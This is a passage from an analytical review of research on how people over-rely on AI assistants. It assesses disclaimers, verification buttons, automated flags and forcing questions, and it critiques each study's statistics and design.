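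Answering so readily is harder to justify when mistakes cost money. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the fourth of the five experiments, which repeated these terms on every question, people with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%. They also consulted the model less and gave more right answers, 16% instead of 11%. But they were still wrong on about 76% of the questions, which would mean a loss of about 36 cents per person over six questions. People without AI, who declined 41%, would have lost about 3 cents.

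Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to withhold judgment, not their capacity to do so. The results fit that conclusion, though the stakes were tiny. Money alone also seems to have had less effect here than money and feedback together had on Shaw and Nave's participants. One likely reason is that a puzzle contains everything needed to check the answer, whereas a person who doesn't remember the cat can't find the answer by thinking harder. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked the answers up.

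The effect occurred even when people did not ask for help. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, like a summary above search results. When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions with the advice and 35% without it.

### Documents and code in real conversations

For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the assistant Claude, studied how people use an assistant outside an experiment. It took 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges, and used a model to record whether each one contained any of 11 behaviours that the company associates with skilled use.

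About one conversation in eight produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. People gave fuller instructions in these conversations. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. These decreases are modest, but they are surprising because people who kept refining their work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as people who did not, and such refining was more common in conversations with artifacts.

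Anthropic offers three explanations. Work that looks finished may seem not to need questioning, as a neat contract summary might to the workshop owner. Accuracy may matter less in these tasks, as when someone designs a screen layout. People may also check the work outside the chat, for instance by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. This third explanation seems especially plausible for code, because running it is a better test than asking Claude whether it works. If the workshop owner took the contract out of her drawer and corrected the deadline without telling Claude, she would also appear in these data as someone who had not checked.

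The data are correlational, as Anthropic says, and describe people who probably took up AI early. They exclude people who asked one question and stopped after the answer. They also don't show whether people question too little, because nobody established which outputs contained mistakes, and leaving a correct output unquestioned does no harm.

Anthropic also found that in 30% of conversations, users told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them. It recommends instructions such as "Push back if my assumptions are wrong". A user who writes this sets up her own invitation to critique. The 30% covers instructions of every kind, so the share of conversations in which users ask for objections or doubts is presumably smaller.

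### The habits of people who miss errors

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, observed more of the process because they planted the errors and recorded what people did on screen. They asked 77 people, recruited at two universities, to do three kinds of task with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and gathered information for a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's ranking was wrong, its summary contained 11 seeded errors, and its travel advice drew on 20 false claims, including wrong admission prices and places that were not in the city. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Liu and colleagues then grouped similar stretches of activity and compared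 them with how much the errors had affected each person's finished work.

Copying was the clearest sign in the travel task. People who kept many of the errors pasted five or six times within a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time, and did not edit the result. People who kept few errors pasted one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted. In the summary and travel tasks, some of those who kept few errors started by scrolling through the task page, apparently to read it before using the chatbot. One reported having "a rough outline in my mind".

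In the ranking task, the people whom the chatbot misled most went back to it for each item, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds. Those it misled less read its answer and then did the ranking on their own. The frequent switching probably meant that people were copying the list one line at a time, not checking it.

A small group of heavily misled users in the same task did show signs of doubt. They paused for a long time and typed and deleted text before messaging the chatbot, but eventually accepted its answer. Asking it again was unlikely to help, because Liu and colleagues had instructed it to defend its mistakes with plausible reasons. These users might have gained more from working out their own ranking or searching the web, which the screen layout allowed.

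The study links habits to missed errors but doesn't show that the habits caused them. A person who knows little about Copenhagen may both paste more and notice fewer errors, so a tool that blocked pasting would not necessarily help her notice more. The conditions also encouraged participants to rely on the chatbot, since they had 15 minutes for each task and the researchers had made the tasks hard enough that people would need it to finish in time.

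### Where people question too little

Most of this evidence comes from puzzles, quizzes and set exercises. But organisations are putting chatbots in front of customers, patients and employees, who usually want to get something done and aren't thinking about accuracy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research on such people and finds few direct studies in real settings. It describes an airline whose chatbot gave misleading information although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. A tribunal held the airline responsible.

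Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it, which researchers often treat as one thing. All 18 studies in their table, including the one by Liu and colleagues, cover reliance, but only six cover checking and two cover suspicion. So when users accept a wrong answer, researchers often can't tell whether the users never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. A reminder might help users who never doubted the answer, but it would do little for those who checked and missed the error.

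People can also get poor results from an assistant for reasons other than accepting too much. In a medical trial that the review describes, three language models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. Members of the public who used the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources. The models could evidently supply far more right answers than people ended up with, so more doubt would not obviously have helped.

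Shaw and Nave's results allow a rough estimate of how much lower people score because they don't question the chatbot. In their first experiment, access to the chatbot raised scores by about 25 points when it was right and lowered them by about 14 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at any error rate, access would improve their scores as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, people would score about 69%, and protecting them completely from its mistakes would add less than one point. They would gain much more by opening the chatbot more often. With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, the same protection would add about seven points.

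So the premise holds in the sense that people who ask an assistant before forming their own answer miss most of the plausible errors they see. They wouldn't necessarily do better by doubting everything more, because the errors they miss when asking a good assistant everyday questions may do little harm on average. The case for more questioning is strongest where a single mistake could do a lot of harm and the user can easily check the answer, as with the defect deadline in the workshop owner's contract.

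It is unknown whether people already question answers about dates, prices and medical advice more than other answers. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents check an answer when it looks suspicious, but people might also be warier of these kinds of content even when nothing looks wrong. According to Blanchard and colleagues, none of the studies they reviewed varied the kind of content to test this.

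## Standing reminders and verification buttons

If people question an AI assistant too little, the simplest remedy is a short reminder that the developer displays with every answer. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one such reminder on medical students: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

A standing reminder is the same for every answer, so it can help the workshop owner judge answers better only indirectly, by getting her to think again or look something up. A verification button can do more if she presses it, because it then opens evidence about the particular answer on the screen.

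### A notice and two rivals

Bo and colleagues compared a notice with two more elaborate designs in the second half of 2024. They recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and excluded three who failed attention checks. Each participant answered two difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars from photographs. They answered before and after seeing the advice, and could earn a small bonus for accuracy both times.

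The researchers had generated the advice beforehand with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most advanced GPT model. They chose at random whether a participant got right or wrong advice on each LSAT question, with equal odds. For the jars, the advice ranged over five levels from very low to very high. A control group saw a recommended answer with a short explanation, and each of the other groups saw one of these variants:

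- The *disclaimer* group saw the same advice plus a sentence telling them to verify it and adapt it to their problem, since the assistant might not know their full context.
- The *uncertainty highlighting* group saw colour on the words that the model had been less sure of when it wrote them. Red marked a probability below about 37%, and pink one below about 61%.
- The *implicit answer* group saw the reasoning without the conclusion. For the jars, they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves.

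Someone who first guesses 300 for a jar, reads advice of 500 and settles on 400 has followed the advice halfway. Bo and colleagues therefore counted reliance in three ways: any move towards the advice, a move of more than half the distance, and a move of nearly all of it. In the table, RLR is the share of helpful advice that people followed, RSR the share of harmful advice that they resisted, and ARR the ratio between following helpful and following harmful advice. An asterisk marks a difference from the control group with a p-value below .05.

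| Task | Measure | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | RLR | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| | RSR | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62* | 0.63* |
| | ARR | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Jars, any move | RLR | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.67* |
| | RSR | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.43* |
| | ARR | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Jars, over half | RLR | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
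| | RSR | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.55* |
| | ARR | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Jars, nearly all | RLR | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30* | 0.34 |
| | RSR | 0.68 | 0.79* | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| | ARR | 1.45 | 1.91 | 1.34 | 1.03 |

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer led people to resist harmful advice more often and follow helpful advice at least as often, as a good invitation to critique should. ARR rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04), and no other design improved it significantly on either task. The d′ calculated from these rates rises from about 0.26 to 0.70, while the threshold for accepting advice hardly changes. This suggests that the disclaimer made people more discerning without making them much more suspicious.

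That result is remarkable for a sentence that carries no information about the answer, but there are good reasons to be careful with it. Bo and colleagues followed their preregistered plan, which did not correct for multiple tests, and they acknowledge that a correction could change which results count as significant. Three designs and two tasks give at least six tests of whether ARR improved. If the designs had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of six would still have a p-value below .05 about a quarter of the time.

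The groups were also small. Each gave about 200 LSAT answers, and judging by how often people were right without advice, the advice would have helped with perhaps 64 of them. The difference between following 66% and 71% of helpful advice is therefore about three decisions. Overall accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36.0% without advice to 46.1% with it, but no group's accuracy differed significantly from the control group's.

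It is also unclear how the notice could have worked. It told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to use outside sources. People who saw the notice also spent about as long on the advice, relative to their first answer, as the control group did. Bo and colleagues suggest that the notice added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of going along with the advice. People can presumably read more critically without reading for longer, so this may be right. But the two-stage test had also given everyone an answer of their own to fall back on when the notice made them hesitate.

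The jar results suggest the opposite. If moving more than half the distance to the advice counts as reliance, the disclaimer group followed 74% of the helpful advice, against 80% in the control group, and 53% of the harmful advice, against 61%. The d′ is almost the same, at 0.56 without the disclaimer and 0.57 with it. Neither drop in reliance is significant alone, but the disclaimer group gave the advice significantly less weight overall (p = .03). The disclaimer seems to have made people doubt the advice in general.

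Highlighting and the implicit answer cut over-reliance on the LSAT questions by more than the disclaimer did, but they also seem to have led people to reject some good advice. How much this matters depends on how often the assistant's advice is helpful when it and the user disagree. If half of that advice is helpful, as in the invented example of a general warning, the LSAT rates give about 55% right decisions for the control group, 57% with highlighting, 61% with the implicit answer and 64% with the disclaimer. If 90% is helpful and people behave the same way, the control group reaches about 64%, compared with 59% for the implicit answer and 53% for highlighting. Only the disclaimer, at about 70%, would still do better than the control, and that depends on the small difference in RLR.

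Highlighting changes with each answer, so it could help more than a fixed notice, but it marks the words a model is uncertain about, which may not be the facts it is uncertain about. A model may give a word a low probability because several synonyms would fit, and a high probability to a wrong number in a familiar phrase. In the owner's summary, it might colour "supplier" and leave "21" unmarked. The researchers gave participants a key to the colours but didn't explain how they had chosen the words.

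The implicit answer led many people to ignore the advice on the jars altogether, perhaps because finishing the sum seemed more trouble than it was worth. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group did. When only a move of more than halfway toward the advice counted as reliance, they followed helpful advice no more often than harmful advice. (The published p-value for the fall in RLR at that threshold, .17, may be a misprint, because the smaller fall when any move counted has a p-value below .001.) People may also find the effort of compulsory steps greater than the benefit.

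In the LSAT task, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had chosen correctly. Across all groups, confidence rose more after a wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after a right one (p = .02). Among the separate groups, this difference was significant only with highlighting. The disclaimer again did best, because among people who followed the advice, only its group gained significantly less confidence from bad advice than from good (p = .04). On the jars, only the implicit answer group gained significantly more confidence after right choices than after wrong ones, and that difference disappeared among people who had followed the advice. Highlighting also lowered people's ratings of the advice on every measure, including accuracy, although the quality of the advice was the same in every group.

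### The same notice in medicine and search

Kıyak and colleagues tested the short notice on 186 fourth-year medical students, who each diagnosed three cases. The researchers wrote every case to fit two diagnoses. When a student chose one, the researchers gave feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that explained why the other was correct. Students who saw no notice changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time, compared with 15.9% for those who saw it prominently displayed.

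The title of their article says that such warnings fail, which somewhat overstates the evidence. These students already relied little on the advice. They gave it a weight of 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice-taking, so a warning had little room to lower it. The estimated effect is also imprecise, and is consistent with the warning either halving or doubling the odds that students changed their diagnosis. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, the experiment could show whether students became more cautious but not whether they caught more errors. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others (p = .059). This difference may be an early sign of closer thinking, or it may be due to chance.

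In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers to search queries about the 2024 European elections. The answers varied in topic, accuracy, cited sources and whether they carried a disclaimer, and participants chose whether to verify them. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made participants significantly more likely to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to do so. Participants were more inclined to verify answers they already doubted.

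Participants made these choices in a survey and did not have to do the checking, such as reading party manifestos, so real checking is probably rarer. The finding about sources is awkward for designers, since citations are supposed to make checking easier. Checking less may be reasonable when the assistant cites a good newspaper, provided that the newspaper did report the claim.

Medical chatbots often carry a different notice, which tells people to see a doctor. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges about complaints such as chest pain and heartburn. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The exchanges also differed in accuracy, tone and the wording of the disclaimers, so the study cannot isolate the effect of disclaimers. Even without a common warning, people could often tell accurate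 answers from inaccurate ones. Between 62% and 87% agreed that the accurate answers were accurate, while 11% to 36% said the same of the inaccurate ones.

Moving the notice may not help much either. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people, who rated how much a disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. Bold type at the end of a passage scored highest, at 3.40, but position made no significant difference. These ratings are a poor measure of influence, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12. Some respondents took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more, so a notice could plausibly backfire, though a few comments can't show how common this is.

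A notice could say something more specific. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the designs they reviewed. They contrast these warnings with a study in which people who read descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail found more errors in three kinds of task. "This assistant often confuses deadlines" would direct the workshop owner to the right line of her summary. But somebody has to know that the warning is true, and a developer who has found that an assistant confuses deadlines will usually try to fix the problem before writing a warning about it.

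### A button that opens the evidence

A button lets users do more than take note of a warning. In *Chat but Verify* (*Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*), Liao and Sundar tested one with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person sent it a prompt from a prepared set, and the assistant replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Some people got a chatty version of the assistant and others a more mechanical one. The press covered the study in September 2026, but Liao and Sundar had already described the same experiment, with the same number of participants, for a conference in June 2025.

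*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, Penn State, 2026) describes a study that compared four versions of a chatbot's screen. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group had a button they could press to see whether evidence supported the answer, a third had to press it to continue, and a fourth had neither. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button. The icon, a form of standing reminder, did not lower trust even when the answers contained claims that one of the researchers called ridiculous.

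McVerry says that "nearly half" of the people who were free to use the verification button did so. Digital Trends reported exactly half, and also that merely seeing the button had almost no effect, but the version that people could only look at was the warning icon. Either way, about half of the people who could check a medical claim with one press didn't. Without any other warning, about half of the false answers would have gone unchecked, however good the evidence behind the button was.

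People who choose to press a button may differ from people who leave it alone. Knor and colleagues found that doubt comes before the decision to verify. If that holds here, those who pressed would have trusted the answer less even if the button had led to an empty page. The compulsory button avoids this problem because people were assigned to it at random. If that whole group trusted the answer less than the group with no button, checking must have lowered their trust. McVerry does not separate the people who chose to press from those who had to, so self-selection could explain part of the reported difference. It probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because people who look for evidence that ginger cures cancer and find none have a good reason to change their minds.

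A more basic limitation is that the assistant gave every participant misinformation. The experiment varied how chatty the assistant was and what kind of check people had, but not whether the answer was true. A participant who believed nothing a chatbot wrote would have seemed an excellent judge, and a button that only displayed "Don't trust this" might have worked as well as one that led to evidence. Lower trust in false claims is good in itself, but without true claims for comparison, it does not show that people became better at telling true claims from false ones or that their trust was better calibrated.

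A verification button may still help more than a standing reminder. If its evidence is sound, it will support true answers as well as undermine false ones, so people who press it should trust the true ones more. This could fail for true claims that are hard to document. The owner's 60-day notice period appears only in a contract in her drawer, so a button that searched the web would find nothing to support it and might lead her to doubt a correct figure.

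### Notices that people have seen before

A common objection to fixed notices is that people stop paying attention to them. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises research on security warnings, reports that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, and that changing its appearance slows this decline. It adds that awareness does little for people who lack the motivation or ability to act on it. Bo and colleagues also worry that people would stop paying attention to their disclaimer. Their experiment could hardly have detected this, because half of all participants finished within ten minutes and those in the disclaimer group saw the notice only four times. A regular user of an assistant may have seen its notice thousands of times. The medical students in Kıyak and colleagues' study probably already knew ChatGPT's notice, which might be another reason why it changed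 nothing.

Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to work best for new users and for tools that people use only occasionally, such as a tutoring chatbot. They also propose including reminders in the conversation with varied wording, or showing them only where errors are especially likely. Besides reducing boredom, showing reminders selectively would indicate when the risk of error is high, which a fixed notice can't do.

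The information in a flag depends on the detector that raises it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It raises 135 flags, of which 40 are justified. A user who checks every flagged answer finds an error about three times in ten, while a user who follows a fixed notice and checks every answer finds one about one time in twenty. But if the assistant improves until only 5 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the same detector raises about 104 flags, of which only 4 are justified. Users would then learn to ignore the flags for much the same reason they ignore fixed notices. They might also treat unflagged answers as verified, though the detector missed ten wrong answers in the first case.

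Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tried flags of this kind for two weeks with 45 frequent chatbot users. Their browser extension sends each exchange to a second model, by default from a different company than the chatbot, and asks it to look for 14 kinds of problem, including overconfidence, flattery and possible fabrication. A small label appears under the chatbot's reply. If the second model finds a problem, the user can click the label to read an explanation and see which passage caused the concern. The label never blocks anything, and users can adjust the extension's sensitivity or pause it.

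Nearly all participants said that they had become more aware of possible harms. One realised that chatbots "may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought". But this awareness did not necessarily lead to a discernible change in behaviour. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the study had only 45 participants and lasted only two weeks, and people who already check the important things have no need to change. Still, the security research would predict this sort of gap between awareness and behaviour. The extension also shows a label saying there are no issues when the second model finds none, which could reassure people about errors that both models miss.

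Participants did tolerate the flags, and found the tool useful and hardly disruptive over the two weeks. Nobody has measured whether they would still open the explanations after six months, with perhaps seven in every ten flags being false alarms.

### Who ought to do the checking

The other objection is moral. A company that sells an assistant and prints "check important info" underneath has left its customers to find the mistakes in its product. Its advertising may also undermine the notice. Blanchard and colleagues observe that the organisation that posts a disclaimer usually markets the system too, and that advertising an assistant as reliable encourages people to treat its output as already checked. The workshop owner could fairly complain about being told in small print to read a contract if she bought her tool because the company advertised that she would never have to read another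 one.

The notice still seems justified, because assistants do make mistakes and people are better off knowing it. Without a notice, someone who has never used an assistant can find this out only by being misled. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, three in ten respondents did not say that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. If a developer removed the notice in order to accept full responsibility, the assistant's answers would be no more accurate. But these reasons don't justify relying on the notice alone, and the evidence that it changes behaviour is limited.

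A notice seems to shift less legal responsibility than critics fear. A tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Lawyers who filed invented citations have not been able to shift the blame to the software either, and courts in several countries have sanctioned them for failing to verify their work. Most of these lawyers probably knew that an AI system could be wrong. A database that Blanchard and colleagues cite had catalogued 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026.

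The customer was allowed to rely on the machine and the lawyers weren't, which makes sense if the duty to check belongs with whoever can do it most easily. An airline can compare its chatbot's answers with its refund policy once, on behalf of every passenger. A lawyer can look up a citation, which a client generally can't do. By the same reasoning, the workshop owner should check the defect deadline herself, because she has the contract and knows what a lost claim would cost her. The developer should test whether the tool misreads deadlines in general, which no single customer could discover from one summary.

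The EU's AI Act divides the work in a similar way for high-risk systems. People oversee the system, and Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system. A notice that the assistant can make mistakes would be a poor way to meet the Article 14 requirement, because it doesn't tell overseers that they may accept a wrong answer even when they know the system errs. A provider could add a sentence warning them of this, but the notices tested so far give little reason to expect that it would change what they do.

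## Questions users must answer before they accept an output

A cognitive forcing function requires users to do something, such as answer a question, before they can continue. Unlike a notice or a verification button, which users can ignore, it also reaches people who would never choose to check, and who may need it more. The drawback is that everyone has to take the extra step, including people whose answer was already right.

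The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where mistakes can be fatal. A pilot goes through a checklist before take-off, and a doctor may have to rule out a heart attack before diagnosing heartburn. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) explains that diagnostic errors often come from bias and from putting information together badly, not from a lack of knowledge. According to research it cites, building a checklist or a pause into the decision improves diagnosis more than teaching doctors about these biases in advance.

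Buçinca and colleagues thought that such steps might also help people who take advice from AI. Weighing every suggestion takes effort, so people seem to act on a general impression of how good the AI is. An explanation beside each suggestion may only make the AI seem better, but a forced step might get people to consider each suggestion.

### Three ways of holding back a suggestion

In the experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals. For each meal they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that had few carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with estimates of how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

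Three of the designs were forcing functions:

- *On demand*: participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
- *Update*: they made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- *Wait*: they saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.

The on-demand design forces very little, since a participant could click for advice at once or do the whole task without it. Buçinca and colleagues describe it as a light form of forcing. They compared the three forcing designs with two simple designs that showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, one of which also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Another group had no AI. The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and neither did the simple ones, so the table combines the designs within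 each type.

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice of ingredient followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removal and replacement both right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Removal and replacement both right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing designs reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient to remove from 64% to 48% (p = .003). When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design picked the right ingredient more than three times as often as people with a simple design. They still did much worse than people without AI, as forcing undid a little less than half of the harm from wrong suggestions.

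But forcing did not make people more accurate across all the meals. The experiment did not measure under-reliance separately, but the published averages allow a rough estimate. A gain of 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have raised total accuracy by nearly 5 points. Total accuracy rose by only 1 point, so people must have lost about 5 points on the meals where the AI was right, falling from roughly 72% to 67%.

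By this estimate, people with a simple design followed right suggestions 72% of the time and wrong ones 64% of the time, a gap of 8 points. With a forcing design, the rates were 67% and 48%, a gap of 19 points. The d′ for these rates rises from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people seem to have become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones as well as more doubtful in general. The two changes nearly cancelled out because the AI was right three times out of four. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, forcing would improve accuracy when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time, and lower it by two or three points when the AI was right 90% of the time.

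Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the designs helped some people more than others. They used a short questionnaire to measure *Need for Cognition*, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into a high and a low half. When the AI was wrong, high scorers got both choices right 11% of the time with a forcing design, up from 2%. Low scorers improved only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The researchers conclude that forcing benefits people who already like to think, and so may widen the gap between them and everyone else.

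That conclusion depends on which choice is measured. On the ingredient to remove, the high scorers went from 8% to 29% and the low scorers from 9% to 26%, both significant gains. The paper tests the designs within each half but doesn't directly test whether one half gained more than the other. The high scorers also over-relied more to begin with. With a simple design, they followed the AI's wrong choice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the low scorers, who more often picked a different wrong ingredient. A low rate of over-reliance can therefore mean that people are making their own mistakes.

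### Two questions about an AI's plan

None of these designs included a question about the AI's suggestion, although later papers sometimes describe them as if they did. For example, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that the 2021 experiment required users to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. Their own experiment did include questions for users, which were about plans, the lists of steps that many assistants now show before or alongside a long piece of work.

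In the summer of 2025, Ghosh and colleagues gave five writing tasks to 214 people in the UK and the United States. They had used GPT-4o to produce a plan and a matching draft for each task beforehand, so everyone judged the same output. The plans for a library notice and for an essay in favour of importing medicines were sound. The other three plans each had a seeded error, which carried over into the draft:

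- For a report on user reviews of an app, one step was to emphasise the positive comments, although many reviewers complained that the app lost reminders or failed to synchronise.
- For a summary of a city council meeting, the plan left out the follow-up actions that the task had asked for.
- For a summary of new research on when Anne Frank died, the plan added steps on broad themes and on the importance of her diary, which the museum's executives didn't need.

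Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready both were for use. Those who had been given questions then answered them. All participants rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers offered a bonus for good feedback and later checked whether the feedback identified the seeded error. Missing an error counted as over-reliance, and rejecting a sound output counted as under-reliance.

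One group of 45 people had to name an assumption behind at least one step. If they chose the flawed step in the app report, they saw a question about the assumptions behind it and two possible answers: "Highlighting positives maintains team confidence and that is most important" and "Presenting a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive". They could select one or both, or write their own.

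Another 50 people got a two-part what-if question. They first answered "Which is the most critical step in the plan?" by choosing from a list. They then typed a few words to answer "What happens if this step fails or changes?" They could answer "No impact". A further 59 people had to answer the assumptions question and then the what-if question, and a control group of 60 only clicked "Proceed".

The comparison between the questions isn't quite fair. GPT-4o wrote the answers about assumptions for each step, and some of them hint at the seeded error. A mention of a "balanced view" of positives and negatives is a good clue to what is wrong with a report that stresses the positives. In the council task, one possible assumption was that action items don't matter to executives, which draws attention to what the plan had left out. The what-if question used the same template for every task and gave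 no such clues. Part of any advantage for the assumptions question may therefore come from GPT-4o's criticism rather than from the effort of looking for assumptions.

### How much the questions helped

According to the study's abstract, the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who answered it missed the fewest seeded errors, and those who answered the what-if question missed significantly more than they did, and the most of any group (corrected p = .008). The published effect size corresponds to a gap of about 19 percentage points if people missed around half of the errors, and a somewhat smaller gap if they missed many more or many fewer.

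But no group differed significantly from the control group in over-reliance, under-reliance or the overall accuracy of its feedback. The raw comparisons show that one question worked better than another, but not that asking it was better than asking nothing. The assumptions group had the lowest rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance, though its lead in under-reliance could easily be due to chance.

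Even the significant difference is less certain than its p-value suggests. The 95 people in the two groups each judged three faulty outputs, and the published statistics are consistent with a test that treated all 285 judgments as independent. Judgments by the same person tend to be similar, so these provide less information than 285 independent judgments would. In a similar test, the assumptions group revised their ratings of the output more often than the control group did (corrected p = .03), but that difference was no longer significant in a model that allowed for individual differences.

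Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the groups in rotation and attribute the unequal group sizes to dropout. Dropout seems unlikely to explain much of the result. If the assumptions question had driven away less patient participants, those who stayed would have looked unusually careful, but the group that had to answer both questions ended up with 59 people, almost as many as the control group.

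The control group also faced some forcing, because its members had to rate each output twice and write feedback for a possible bonus. Most people do far less before they use a draft, so a question might make more difference in an ordinary tool than it did in this study.

*Think Before You Accept* (2026) separates some of these steps. Sixty-five students had to accept or reject each of eight AI writing suggestions and give a short written reason each time. A second group made the same eight decisions without giving reasons, so any difference between these two groups comes from having to write a justification. A third group could accept or reject all the suggestions at once, as most commercial writing tools allow. But a problem kept some of its members from making informed decisions on individual suggestions, so the study used this group only as a rough baseline. An experiment on compulsory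 questions needs a working group like this, because most users of a writing tool never have to consider the suggestions one by one.

### An adjusted result that points the other way

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for repeated judgments by the same person, participants' backgrounds and differences between the tasks. This analysis is better than the raw tests, but its result seems to contradict the abstract. In the model, people who answered the assumptions question had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75).

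Taken literally, the results mean that the question reduced accuracy. More likely, the model's outcome is reversed, and the figures labelled as accuracy are error rates. The last column of the table shows what the figures would be in that case.

| Group | Rank on raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy, as published | Adjusted accuracy, if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both questions | 2 | 42% | 58% |
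| No question | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The published order is the reverse of the raw order. Adjustment should not reverse the order in this experiment, because everybody did the same five tasks and the groups were similar in most of the ways the researchers measured. The results for the tasks are reversed too. People's feedback on outputs with a seeded error was less accurate in the raw data but more accurate in the model. According to the appendix, the low figure for the assumptions group is also a sign that its members made fewer mistakes, which makes sense only if the figure measures mistakes.

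If the outcome is reversed, the odds of accurate feedback were about 2.2 times as high with the assumptions question as without any question. The model would then be the study's best evidence that the question helps, stronger than the raw comparison with the control group. But other numbers in the appendix are inconsistent. A follow-up test gives p = .33 for the difference between the assumptions group and the control group, while the odds ratio for the same difference has p = .002. The follow-up test also gives a lower p-value, .06, for the smaller difference between the assumptions group and the group with both questions.

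The researchers could resolve this by checking how they coded the outcome. Until they do, the study gives reasonable evidence that the assumptions question, with its clues, worked better than the what-if question, and at most suggestive evidence that it worked better than no question. The accuracy measure in the model also combines missed errors with false alarms, so even a corrected model would not by itself show that over-reliance fell.

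### Why the what-if question may have missed errors

For the what-if question, people chose the most critical step, which was not necessarily the flawed one. Someone who chose the step about grouping the app reviews by theme might have answered that the report would be disorganized without it, which is true but only confirms that a sound step is useful. The question was even less suited to the council summary, because people could not choose a step that the plan had left out.

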